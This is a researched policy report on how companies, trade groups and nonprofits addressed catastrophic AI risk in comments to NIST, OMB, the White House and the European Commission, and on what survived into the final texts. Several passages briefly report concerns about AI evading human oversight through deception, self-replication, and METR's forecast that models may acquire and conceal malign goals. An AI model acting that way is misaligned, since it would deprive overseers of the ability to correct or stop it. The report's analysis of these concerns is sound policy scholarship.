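# How Industry Groups Describe Catastrophic AI Risk in Public Comments to Regulators

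## How public comments feed into AI rules and guidance

Before a government body in the United States or the European Union settles a rule or guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), it usually asks the public for written comments. Anyone may submit one, and companies submit many, either directly or through trade associations that file on their members' behalf. Some of these comments discuss catastrophic risk, meaning very large and hard-to-reverse harm such as mass-casualty weapons, major attacks on infrastructure, or AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Some companies ask officials to include these risks in the text, others want them left out, and many acknowledge the risks but ask for a narrower document.

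Five bodies matter most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, directs how federal agencies operate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants. The European Commission drafts EU law. Officials' duty to respond to comments ranges from a written answer that a court can require to no response at all.

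### A docket, and one comment's path through it

A docket is the public file of one proceeding, containing the agency's documents and the comments the agency received. Most US agencies post their dockets on Regulations.gov. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found 40 federal dockets at ten agencies that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response.

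In July 2024, NIST released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The term comes from President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). NIST (2024) asked for comments by September 9 and warned that it might not consider late ones. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, filed a detailed response that month.

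The US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit responsible for the draft, then revised it. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had sent feedback. The institute published a second draft in January 2025 and took comments on it until March 15. The AI Alliance said on its website that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations.

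It is hard to tell how much credit the Alliance deserves, because the claim is its own, other commenters may well have asked for the same changes, and NIST had no obligation to record whose suggestion led to which edit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on loss of control, commented on the same draft. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), its staff accepted that the draft dealt with misuse by malicious people and asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The second draft kept misuse as its subject, but MIRI had asked for later documents, so this neither granted nor refused its request.

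### Notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act

Commenters have the most leverage when an agency makes a binding rule. Under section 553 of the US *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Interested persons can then submit written data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

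In practice, rulemaking often has additional steps. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency may first publish an advance notice asking whether and how it should regulate. A White House office reviews rules that have large economic effects or raise important policy issues, both before the draft is published and before the rule becomes final. Comment periods generally last 30 to 60 days, or 180 days or more for complex rules, and some agencies open a second period in which people can respond to each other's comments. The agency can then drop the rule, finalize it with minor changes, or publish a supplemental proposal if the changes are major.

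An agency must base its decision on the record, which consists of the comments, the scientific data, expert opinion and the facts it has gathered. It may not decide by counting supporters against opponents. According to a Federal Register (2014) help page, officials often group comments by concern and answer the group, usually in the final rule. The preamble, where the agency explains its decision, is therefore a good place to start tracing an argument through a rulemaking.

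The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) recounts how courts added that duty. For decades, judges treated silence on a major objection as a sign that the agency had acted arbitrarily. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described replying as a step in the procedure itself, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A comment usually counts as significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Courts have excused agencies from answering comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or hidden deep in a long advocacy document.

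The line is hard to apply. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about the same land conservancy's comment on a tax rule. One found the Treasury's answer too thin, and the other found that the comment needed no answer. The exception for speculation matters especially for catastrophic risk, because many industry commenters call that risk speculative. A commenter who fears loss of control and wants an enforceable right to a reply has good reason to include evidence.

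A court can put a rule on hold if the agency did not adequately answer a comment. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned an air-pollution plan for 23 states. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen the controls that would be most cost-effective if all 23 took part, and commenters warned that the calculation might change if some dropped out. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states, but did not explain whether the same controls would still make sense. Twelve states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the targeted emissions, did drop out, and the Supreme Court put the plan on hold by a 5–4 vote. According to Levin, Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that only one comment in a voluminous file had raised the objection, and that it had done so ambiguously.

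Company lawyers can file every objection in detail, and Levin cites a worry among scholars that well-funded groups can bombard an agency this way. But *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, from the research network Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), notes that a final rule seldom differs drastically from the proposal, and that officials may simply disagree with an objection that lacks evidence. Researchers still dispute whether comments change rules at all, and whose comments do.

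### Requests, guidance and memoranda

Most US proceedings on AI fall outside these protections. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy, interpretative rules, agency management and contracts, which cover nearly everything NIST and OMB have written about AI.

The loosest form of public comment is the request for information (RFI), in which an agency asks questions and may or may not go on to propose a rule. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and it accepted comments until March 15. NITRD, the federal office that posted the responses, counts 10,068 of them on its page *Comments Received in Response to*. None of the respondents had a right to a reply. Because an RFI comes with no draft, a concern can be missing from the eventual plan without anyone having deleted it.

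Draft guidance gives commenters a text to respond to, but agencies are usually not required to publish it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, issued a nonbinding recommendation decades ago that agencies normally take comments on policy statements likely to have a substantial impact on the public. A 2007 Office of Management and Budget bulletin, which Levin cites, required agencies to invite comments on economically significant guidance and post responses.

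NIST issues no binding rules on AI. What people call the "final rule" in a NIST docket is guidance, and NIST describes AI 800-1 as "voluntary best practices". Companies still fight over the wording, with reason, because other officials can give a voluntary text force by referring to it. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety-test results under forthcoming NIST guidance. He also told officials to work towards making security guidelines that drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mandatory for critical infrastructure.

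An OMB memorandum binds federal agencies. It affects companies only indirectly, because agencies buy a great deal of software and pass the conditions on to sellers. OMB can issue these memoranda without public comment because they concern agency management. It still took comments on its first AI memorandum in late 2023.

### The Commission's "Have Your Say" consultations

The European Commission collects comments through its Have Your Say website. It can ask for them on a short outline of a planned measure, through a questionnaire while staff prepare the proposal, and again once the Commission has adopted the proposal. The site displays the submissions, and officials generally summarise them in a report instead of answering each one. EU law has no general counterpart to the American duty to respond, so a company cannot get an EU regulation overturned on the ground that the Commission ignored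 its letter.

The Commission also only proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt. For the EU AI Act, the Commission consulted on a policy paper in 2020 and published its proposal in April 2021, and the law was finalized in 2024. A company that failed to persuade the Commission had three more years to make its case to legislators, mostly outside any consultation. So when the Act departs from the 2021 proposal, the public comments are only one of several possible causes, and often not the most likely one.

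Once the law was in place, the Commission consulted again, this time on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models able to perform a wide range of tasks. The comments it received fed into a voluntary code of practice that helps companies meet their mandatory duties under the Act.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Several of the American dockets exist because of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on the safety of AI models, which led to NIST's misuse draft. He gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, including minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. He could only encourage independent regulators such as the NRC to take part.

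President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31. It told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the old order and identify any actions that stood in the way of a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. OMB got 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing, and the advisers got 180 days to write the AI Action Plan.

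The comment period for NIST's second misuse draft stayed open for almost two months after the order behind it was revoked. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention since then, from AI safety to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. It treats Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as a continuation of that shift. Under the order, developers may volunteer advanced models for a 30-day government review before wider release. A concern may have disappeared from a US text after January 2025 because of the election, regardless of what companies wrote in the docket.

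### Four catastrophic concerns

Commenters use "catastrophic" loosely, so this report tracks four concerns and uses the same name for each throughout. All four have a basis in Executive Order 14110.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse: someone uses AI to make, obtain or use such a weapon. Biden's order stressed models that would substantially lower the barrier for non-experts.
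- Large-scale cyberattack: someone uses AI to find and exploit software flaws automatically, against many targets or very important ones.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. The order referred to models that evade human oversight through deception, and it made developers report any tests for self-replication.
- Failure of critical systems: AI inside a power grid, hospital or reactor breaks down or misleads its operators, with severe results and no attacker involved. The order required yearly assessments of such weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

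A case's category depends on its cause. A city blackout counts as a cyberattack if a criminal group uses a model to cause it, but as a critical system failure if the grid's own AI controller causes it by mistake. An AI agent that breaks into a network against its operators' instructions falls under loss of control, even though it is hacking. Discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses fall outside the four categories, although the order covered them at length and many commenters write only about them.

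### How far a concern survives

Survival means what becomes of a concern in the final text, on a scale of four levels. The examples are invented.

| Level | Treatment in the final text | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Someone must act on the concern | "Developers shall test each covered model for help with nerve agents before release." |
| Recommended practice | The text advises an action and leaves the choice open | "Developers should consider testing models for help with nerve agents." |
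| Mention only | The text names the risk and attaches no action to it | "AI may also create new chemical risks." |
| Absent | The concern does not appear | A draft has a page on nerve agents, and the final text deals only with accuracy and privacy. |

A NIST document cannot by itself rise above the second level, so a recommended practice is the best result a worried commenter could hope for there, but the same wording in the AI Act would be a weak result. The scale also doesn't measure scope. A duty can stay binding while officials cut the number of models it applies to from fifty to three, and readers can detect this only by comparing the draft with the final text. This comparison also keeps them from counting a concern as dropped when the draft never contained it.

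### Caricature, narrowing and rebuttal

Commenters who oppose a concern may caricature, narrow or rebut it. A caricature describes the concern as a claim its holders did not make. A reader can check for this by comparing the commenter's description with the holders' own words and asking whether the holders would accept the description as a fair statement of their view. If they would, the commenter is either narrowing the concern, by asking for a text that covers less of it, or rebutting it, by giving reasons to think it wrong or overstated.

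Suppose the authors of a draft have written that an AI model could give a novice enough help to make a dangerous virus. These invented replies show the difference:

- Caricature: "The draft treats every student with a biology question as a terrorist."
- Narrowing: "The guidance should cover models that can coach a novice through growing a virus, and leave out those that only summarise textbooks."
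- Rebuttal: "In our trial, novices with the model got no further in the laboratory than novices with a search engine, so the extra testing is not worth its cost."

A comment caricatures a concern about AI if it misdescribes that concern, whether its tone is sarcastic or polite. A company that describes a risk accurately and then calls it speculative is disputing the risk, even if the company is wrong. People who worry about AI disagree with one another, and someone has made almost any extreme claim, so even a distorted description may match something that someone has said. A comment should therefore be compared with the draft or the particular argument it answers.

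### The proceedings covered

Only one of these proceedings, on the AI Act itself, led to a law that binds companies directly. The White House and Commerce Department requests produced policy documents. Those requests matter mainly because commenters reused their arguments in other dockets.

| Proceeding | Comment period and volume | Type of final text |
|---|---|---|
| NRC: AI strategic plan | July to August 2022 | Agency plan (2023) |
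| OMB: federal agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | November to December 2023 | Memorandum binding on agencies (2024), with a replacement in 2025 |
| Commerce Department: AI models with openly available weights | February to March 2024; more than 300 comments | Policy report (2024) |
| NIST: misuse of dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1) | July to September 2024, more than 70 experts; second draft, January to March 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
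| FDA: AI in drug decisions and in medical devices | January to April 2025 | Non-binding guidance |
| White House: AI Action Plan | February to March 2025; 10,068 responses | Government plan (2025) |
| NIST: security of AI agents | January to March 2026 | Request for information, to inform voluntary guidance |
| European Commission: AI Act | 2020, more than 1,200 contributions; 2021, about 300 | Binding EU regulation (2024) |
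| European Commission: general-purpose AI | July to September 2024; nearly 430 submissions | Voluntary code of practice (2025) |

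## Who comments on federal AI policy, and how they differ on catastrophic risk

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Paul McCartney were among the people who sent or signed the 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan. According to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan*, more than 400 Hollywood actors, directors, producers and musicians signed one letter about copyright.

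Most responses came from individuals. *AI in every home*, by two analysts at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, reports about 755 responses from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, scientific associations and academics. Nearly all of the roughly 9,000 individuals raised copyright, so the total number of responses is a poor guide to how many people wrote about catastrophic risk.

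Organizations make up a larger share of the longer submissions than of the short ones. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments from federal AI dockets and set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much substance. Individuals wrote about four-fifths of those short comments. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments left after further pruning, more than any other group.

### Sorting ten thousand letters by worldview

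Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) provide the most detailed analysis of the Action Plan responses in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study. They read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from trade associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. For the full set, they used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify each response by type of sender and assign it up to two of six "worldviews", one primary and one secondary.

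Accelerationists want speed and little regulation. Responsible AI advocates stress fairness, documentation and accountability, while open AI innovators want models and data that anyone can use. Public interest advocates emphasize rights and equity, and national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset against rival countries. The remaining group, safety advocates, is the most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. The instructions to the model defined a safety advocate as someone who "prioritizes minimizing long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI" and supports alignment (getting systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and safeguards on release. The cue phrases listed for this group included "existential harm" and "containment".

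The model discarded 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or too vague, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology firms and investors, and 9,318 from what the researchers called civil society. The researchers describe safety advocates as a small, tightly knit coalition. They found little advocacy for safety among companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

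That finding about companies is the most reliable part of the study because it rests on submissions that people read. The totals for the wider groups are harder to interpret. Civil society makes up 97 percent of the retained responses and includes every individual, non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase and, by explicit instruction, every trade association, so the US Chamber of Commerce is in the same group as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. There are too few trade associations to shift the civil society percentages much, but putting them there removes some of industry's most practiced commenters from the industry columns. The large-company group has only 16 members, so reclassifying one filing moves its primary percentages by six points.

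The labels are also uncertain. When the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the two models agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time but on worldview only about 85 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole set, the worldview labels of roughly 1,400 responses would depend on which model sorted them. The models could also agree on a wrong label. The researchers corrected some mistakes by hand. They also refined the instructions after the comparison, so the 85 percent figure applies to an earlier version of them.

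The count of safety advocates is also a loose proxy for concern about catastrophe, and it could err either way. The model's instructions were to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, and they listed "containment" as a cue for both that label and the safety advocate label. Since the White House had asked how to keep America ahead, a company worried about biological weapons had good reason to write about adversaries and national security. Its filing could easily count as hawkish and not as safety advocacy, particularly with only two labels available. Conversely, the researchers named Intel as a safety advocate because it recommended secure hardware and tools for tracing a product's supply chain, which have little to do with the four concerns tracked here.

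### What the companies asked for

Anthropic (2025) went furthest of the large developers. Carvão and colleagues describe it as an advocate of mandatory testing, but its filing made this conditional, saying that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them. Anthropic argued that officials could not yet judge this because they lacked the means to produce and weigh the evidence. So for the time being it asked the government to build that capacity by keeping the AI Safety Institute, having NIST and the intelligence agencies develop national security evaluations, and giving testers access to classified computing.

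Anthropic supported the argument with its own results. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had made "concerning improvements" in helping with parts of biological weapons development, a finding it had checked in exercises with the American and British safety institutes. It also reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most questions about biological weaponization even when the malicious purpose was plain. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but it worried that a later model with equally weak safeguards might be.

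Biological weapons and cyberattacks therefore got most of the attention. Loss of control came up only indirectly, among the security recommendations, where Anthropic proposed a study of the security needed to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic did not define what evidence would be enough to trigger required testing. This leaves the main point of dispute open, because people who disagree about whether that evidence already exists or is years away could accept the same wording.

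OpenAI, Google and Meta put more weight on federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies down, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that companies would get some relief from state rules in exchange for giving the government voluntary access to their models. According to TechTarget, Google asked specifically for preemption of state rules "on frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable models. Meta said that differing state laws would be unworkable.

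Preemption bears directly on catastrophic risk because a state had come closest to imposing duties on developers. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied documentation and review requirements to the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If Congress overrode state laws and put only a voluntary program in their place, no developer would have a binding duty to test for catastrophic misuse. If it instead paired preemption with Anthropic's conditional requirement, developers could still have such a duty.

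Meta and Anthropic also disagreed about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta told the White House that open models were the foundation of American leadership and that export controls on them would only weaken the United States. IBM argued that wider access lets more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, and Amazon also treated openness as a security problem. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models false and said the country needed both. On this issue, a company's view of catastrophic risk tends to match its product. Meta gives its weights away and Anthropic keeps its weights private, though both positions may be sincere.

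IBM and Microsoft preferred voluntary, risk-based rules fitted to particular sectors. IBM wanted controls on the specific uses that pose the greatest risk to people, and suggested voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits. According to IAPP's comparison of the filings, it also asked policymakers to concentrate on AI that makes a "consequential decision", such as one with legal effects on a person. Microsoft asked the government to fund NIST properly, arguing that customers would not adopt systems they did not trust.

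Regulating high-risk uses of AI can address failures of critical systems, since a hospital or power company is a known user in a known sector. It does much less to stop someone from using a general chatbot to plan a nerve agent attack, because no business has deployed the system for that purpose and no sector regulator is watching. A company can therefore support serious rules for high-risk uses that barely address CBRN misuse.

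Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Andreessen Horowitz objected to rules based on "speculative fear", an argument the next section examines. True Ventures opposed holding developers liable for downstream harms and proposed a law to limit their liability, but it also wanted a center where companies could share intelligence about cyber threats. The security company CrowdStrike warned that AI had already given unsophisticated attackers the abilities of a nation-state. Cyberattack was the only catastrophic concern a firm could raise in this docket without seeming to oppose industry.

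Trade associations mostly took positions similar to those of the established technology companies. The Business Software Alliance asked for one harmonized standard, and the Chamber of Commerce accepted targeted export controls while warning against excessive burdens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI developers support, was an exception. It described its purpose as managing the most significant national security and public safety risks of frontier AI, including chemical and biological ones.

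Some nonprofits asked for more than any of these companies did. The Center for AI Policy, which worked on catastrophic risk, asked for legislation aimed at large models that could threaten national security, and said that most smaller systems were relatively benign. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, urged standards for both catastrophic risks and present ones, such as discrimination and privacy harms.

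### What the White House kept

The White House published the Plan on July 23, 2025. It is advisory, so no concern in it could rank above a recommended practice on the survival scale. Judging by the summary in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) and IAPP's comparison of the Plan with the comments, all four catastrophic concerns have some counterpart in it.

| Concern | What filers asked for | Counterpart in the Plan | Survival |
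|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Government testing of models, and required testing by developers if evidence supports it (Anthropic) | Biosecurity measures, national security assessments | Recommended practice; no required testing |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Sharing of threat intelligence (True Ventures, Anthropic) | Cybersecurity measures | Recommended practice |
| Loss of control | A study of security for highly agentic models (Anthropic) | Investment in understanding how AI systems work, so that people can control them better | Recommended practice, as research |
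| Failure of critical systems | Guardrails on high-risk uses (many organizations) | Evaluation of performance and reliability in all sectors | Recommended practice; no guardrails |

The White House's AI Action Plan changed the terms used to describe AI risks more than the subjects covered. It treated biological and cyber risks as matters of national security and loss of control as a research problem, and it placed no testing duty on developers. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the stronger safety testing and security coordination and said that many of the recommendations reflected its own filing. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development as next steps.

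Supporters of preemption got part of what they wanted. Only Congress could override state laws in general, so the White House told OMB to work with agencies on limiting discretionary AI funding to states whose rules might undermine that funding. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The IAPP analysts list these steps among the Plan's departures from the comments as a whole, though they depart much less from the filings of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

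IAPP found that the Plan left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses. Its analysts noted that even many organizations that shared the administration's preference for fast development saw some need for guardrails.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They cleaned the full set of letters and applied topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. They then compared the topics of each type of sender with those in the Plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other senders wrote more about its development. The Plan's topics were mostly those of the private sector: security, policies and development.

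The comparison shows whose subjects appear in the Plan, but not whose requests prevailed. Two letters that take opposite sides on mandatory testing use much the same words, so a topic model will tend to group them together. The order of events also makes influence hard to infer. President Trump had ordered a policy of AI dominance in January 2025, before the comment period opened, and companies wrote their letters to suit it. Vice President JD Vance disparaged "hand-wringing about safety" while the comment period was open. Any similarities between the letters and the Plan may come from the same earlier text.

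The large developers had little reason to complain about the outcome. In another filing to the same White House office in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the Plan recognized AI's importance to the national interest, and focused on energy and infrastructure. The company positions described here date from 2025 and may not reflect what the same firms want at the end of 2026.

### The charge that safety arguments serve incumbents

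Critics have long suspected that companies warn about catastrophe out of self-interest. One criticism is that large developers want strict rules, such as licensing, because small competitors could not afford to comply. Another is that talk of future disasters distracts officials from harms that AI already causes. Both criticisms concern motive and give no reason to think the risk is small, so a reader could accept either and still believe that models will help people build weapons.

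The first version comes from a classic theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its private interests. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues tested it through 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts who follow the policy process. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and similar organizations, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

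Most of the experts feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, the opposite of what the classic theory predicts. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet sold their products successfully. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The first reason has become less convincing, since by March 2025 Anthropic described itself as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country. The second is still persuasive, because anyone who can pay for the training run can probably pay for the tests too.

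A former congressional staffer described a more plausible self-interested motive to the researchers. Large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. This could apply to Anthropic, which already ran the kinds of tests it thought the government might one day require. The objection is weaker against rules that cover only the largest models, as the Center for AI Policy proposed, because most startups would be exempt.

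The 2025 filings also fit poorly with the classic theory that incumbents want strict rules as a barrier to competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Meta asked Washington to remove the strictest rules on offer. The competition charge applies best to Anthropic's request for export restrictions on model weights, which would burden companies that publish their weights far more than those that do not. Accusers have interests too, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some regulatory capture claims made by companies, citing Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

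Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to obtain weaker regulation, which is nearly the reverse of the classic accusation. In their account, a developer presents its evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, and builds voluntary commitments around them. When legislators propose binding rules, the same developer says the science of evaluation is too young. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California that this "nascency" was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, and OpenAI had used the same word in a 2023 comment to a federal agency. The policy then becomes more research, while the voluntary system continues.

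OpenAI's proposed exchange in 2025 is close to a pure example, since it offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state law. Anthropic's filing also put gathering evidence ahead of any duty, but it fits less well because it asked for government testers who could check a company's claims and accepted a requirement in principle. Yew and Judge do not say that safety techniques fail, and evaluation science may really have been immature. A company could answer the suspicion by stating in advance what result would make it support a binding rule. Anthropic's phrase "critical national security risks" leaves that result vague.

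The argument about diversion has some support in the interviews. Fifteen of the 17 experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. One described companies using workshops to frame which harms officials regard as important, and another said that a focus on text and image generation leaves police and military uses unexamined. Neither example is specifically about catastrophe, though. Later writers make the general argument more strongly. Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials in a hurry to protect the public from perceived threats turn for advice to the companies they mean to regulate.

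Public comments are probably a minor way for companies to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues found that comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. They note that companies have large advantages elsewhere, in lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

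The Action Plan is the best evidence for critics who argue that attention to catastrophic risk diverts attention from present harms. The White House kept biosecurity and national security testing in the plan but told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. However, the filings probably did not cause these removals. IAPP found that only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority in their comments, and President Trump's January order had already called for AI free of "engineered social agendas".

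## The argument that catastrophic risks are speculative

The most direct objection to putting catastrophic risk in an official text is that the catastrophe has not happened, so rules should wait. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made this objection to the White House in March 2025. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a summary of the firm's filing, asks officials to enforce existing laws against people who do harm with AI and to spare developers "onerous regulatory requirements based on speculative fear".

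Two comments from 2024 make this argument in more detail. NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, responded to NIST's draft on misuse in *Comments on the Jul-2024 NIST AI Safety Paper* (2024). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, responded to a Commerce Department agency's questions about models with openly available weights in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. Stout (2024), ICLE's director of innovation policy, argued there that the risks are largely hypothetical, so proposals to regulate AI "descend quickly into an exercise in shadowboxing".

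The word "speculative" covers four claims, and each needs a different answer.

- No observed harm: AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and existing law covers the harms it does cause.
- No reliable measurement: nobody can test well enough how much danger a given model adds.
- High cost of precaution: rules would slow useful products and weigh most on small firms.
- No legal authority: the agency writing the text has no power over the subject, however real the risk.

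A better test of whether a model can help someone make nerve agents would weaken the claim about measurement, but it would not change what a rule costs. Even an attack would not weaken the claim about legal authority, which NetChoice made at the greatest length. NetChoice argued that Congress had asked NIST only for voluntary technical standards, and that the draft would become compulsory in practice because federal agencies put NIST standards into contracts, states copy them into law and judges consult them in negligence cases. It cited recent Supreme Court decisions that require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it takes on questions of vast economic and political significance.

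In those cases agencies had used legal powers, for example to cancel student debt, whereas NIST was publishing advice, though that advice does put indirect pressure on companies. The argument also has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, since someone who expects a model to help build a weapon next year could accept all of it and take the concern to Congress.

### What NIST and the executive order had written

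NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) lists seven difficulties in measuring misuse, including imitating a real attacker. NetChoice wrote that NIST "sets these challenges aside" and quoted one of NIST's safeguards: "Stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk." NetChoice argued that much of the nation's industrial base would never have developed if officials had treated earlier inventions this way.

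The quoted words appear in the draft as the label of one row in an appendix table of safeguards that organizations "can consider". The text beside the label is much milder, stating that if other practical safeguards cannot protect a model from misuse, "it may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly or not to develop the model. NetChoice left out that condition.

NIST also told organizations to take steps to address the difficulties. It warned that inexpensive early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, and it told developers to weigh a model's benefits against the risk of misuse when deciding how much risk to accept. NIST's staff would hardly have accepted NetChoice's version as fair, so the comment caricatures their view on this point.

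NetChoice's complaint about tone is easier to defend. Its website summary, *Comment for the Record on the July 2024 NIST AI Safety Paper* (2024), called the draft "unfortunately pessimistic". The draft is about misuse and covers little of AI's benefits, so a reader can reasonably dislike the emphasis. The summary also mentions "scare tactics", which is hard to reconcile with a draft that has two pages on why risk estimates are unreliable.

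The comparison with earlier inventions is weak because NetChoice did not name any. Aircraft and medicines both became large American industries while regulators required tests before sale. The existing laws that NetChoice listed concern health privacy, credit, discrimination, defamation and election deepfakes. None deals with weapons or cyberattacks, the two kinds of misuse that NIST listed first. NetChoice could have cited laws against both, although those laws mostly punish attackers after an attack.

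ICLE's comment was more selective about which risks it called hypothetical. Stout accepted that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are "obvious subjects for regulatory control", but objected to another part of Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Stout called this a giant loophole that could cover almost any useful AI system.

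That complaint has some merit, since any chatbot can write a deceptive message and the order did not say how much deception was enough. But Stout also said that any "sufficiently sophisticated statistical-analysis tool" could qualify, which misdescribes the order. The definition covers only broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Stout reached the wider reading by drawing on the order's general definition of AI. The comment also restated evasion through deception as "bypassing human decision making", which would describe even a thermostat. Though polite in tone, this caricatures a concern about loss of control as a concern about automation.

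NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) made no claim about catastrophe that Andreessen Horowitz could have misdescribed. It asked how to sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The firm did not specify in its summary whose fear it meant.

Some people with such concerns wrote to the same docket. *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, claimed that AI systems were rapidly improving at long independent tasks, that they were improving at AI research in a potentially destabilizing feedback loop, and that they would "plausibly end up with unintended and/or malign goals" and conceal them. The last claim is a forecast and can fairly be called speculative, but the first describes a measurable trend. METR's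 requests included better security at leading developers and narrow standards for when and how developers should measure what their models can do.

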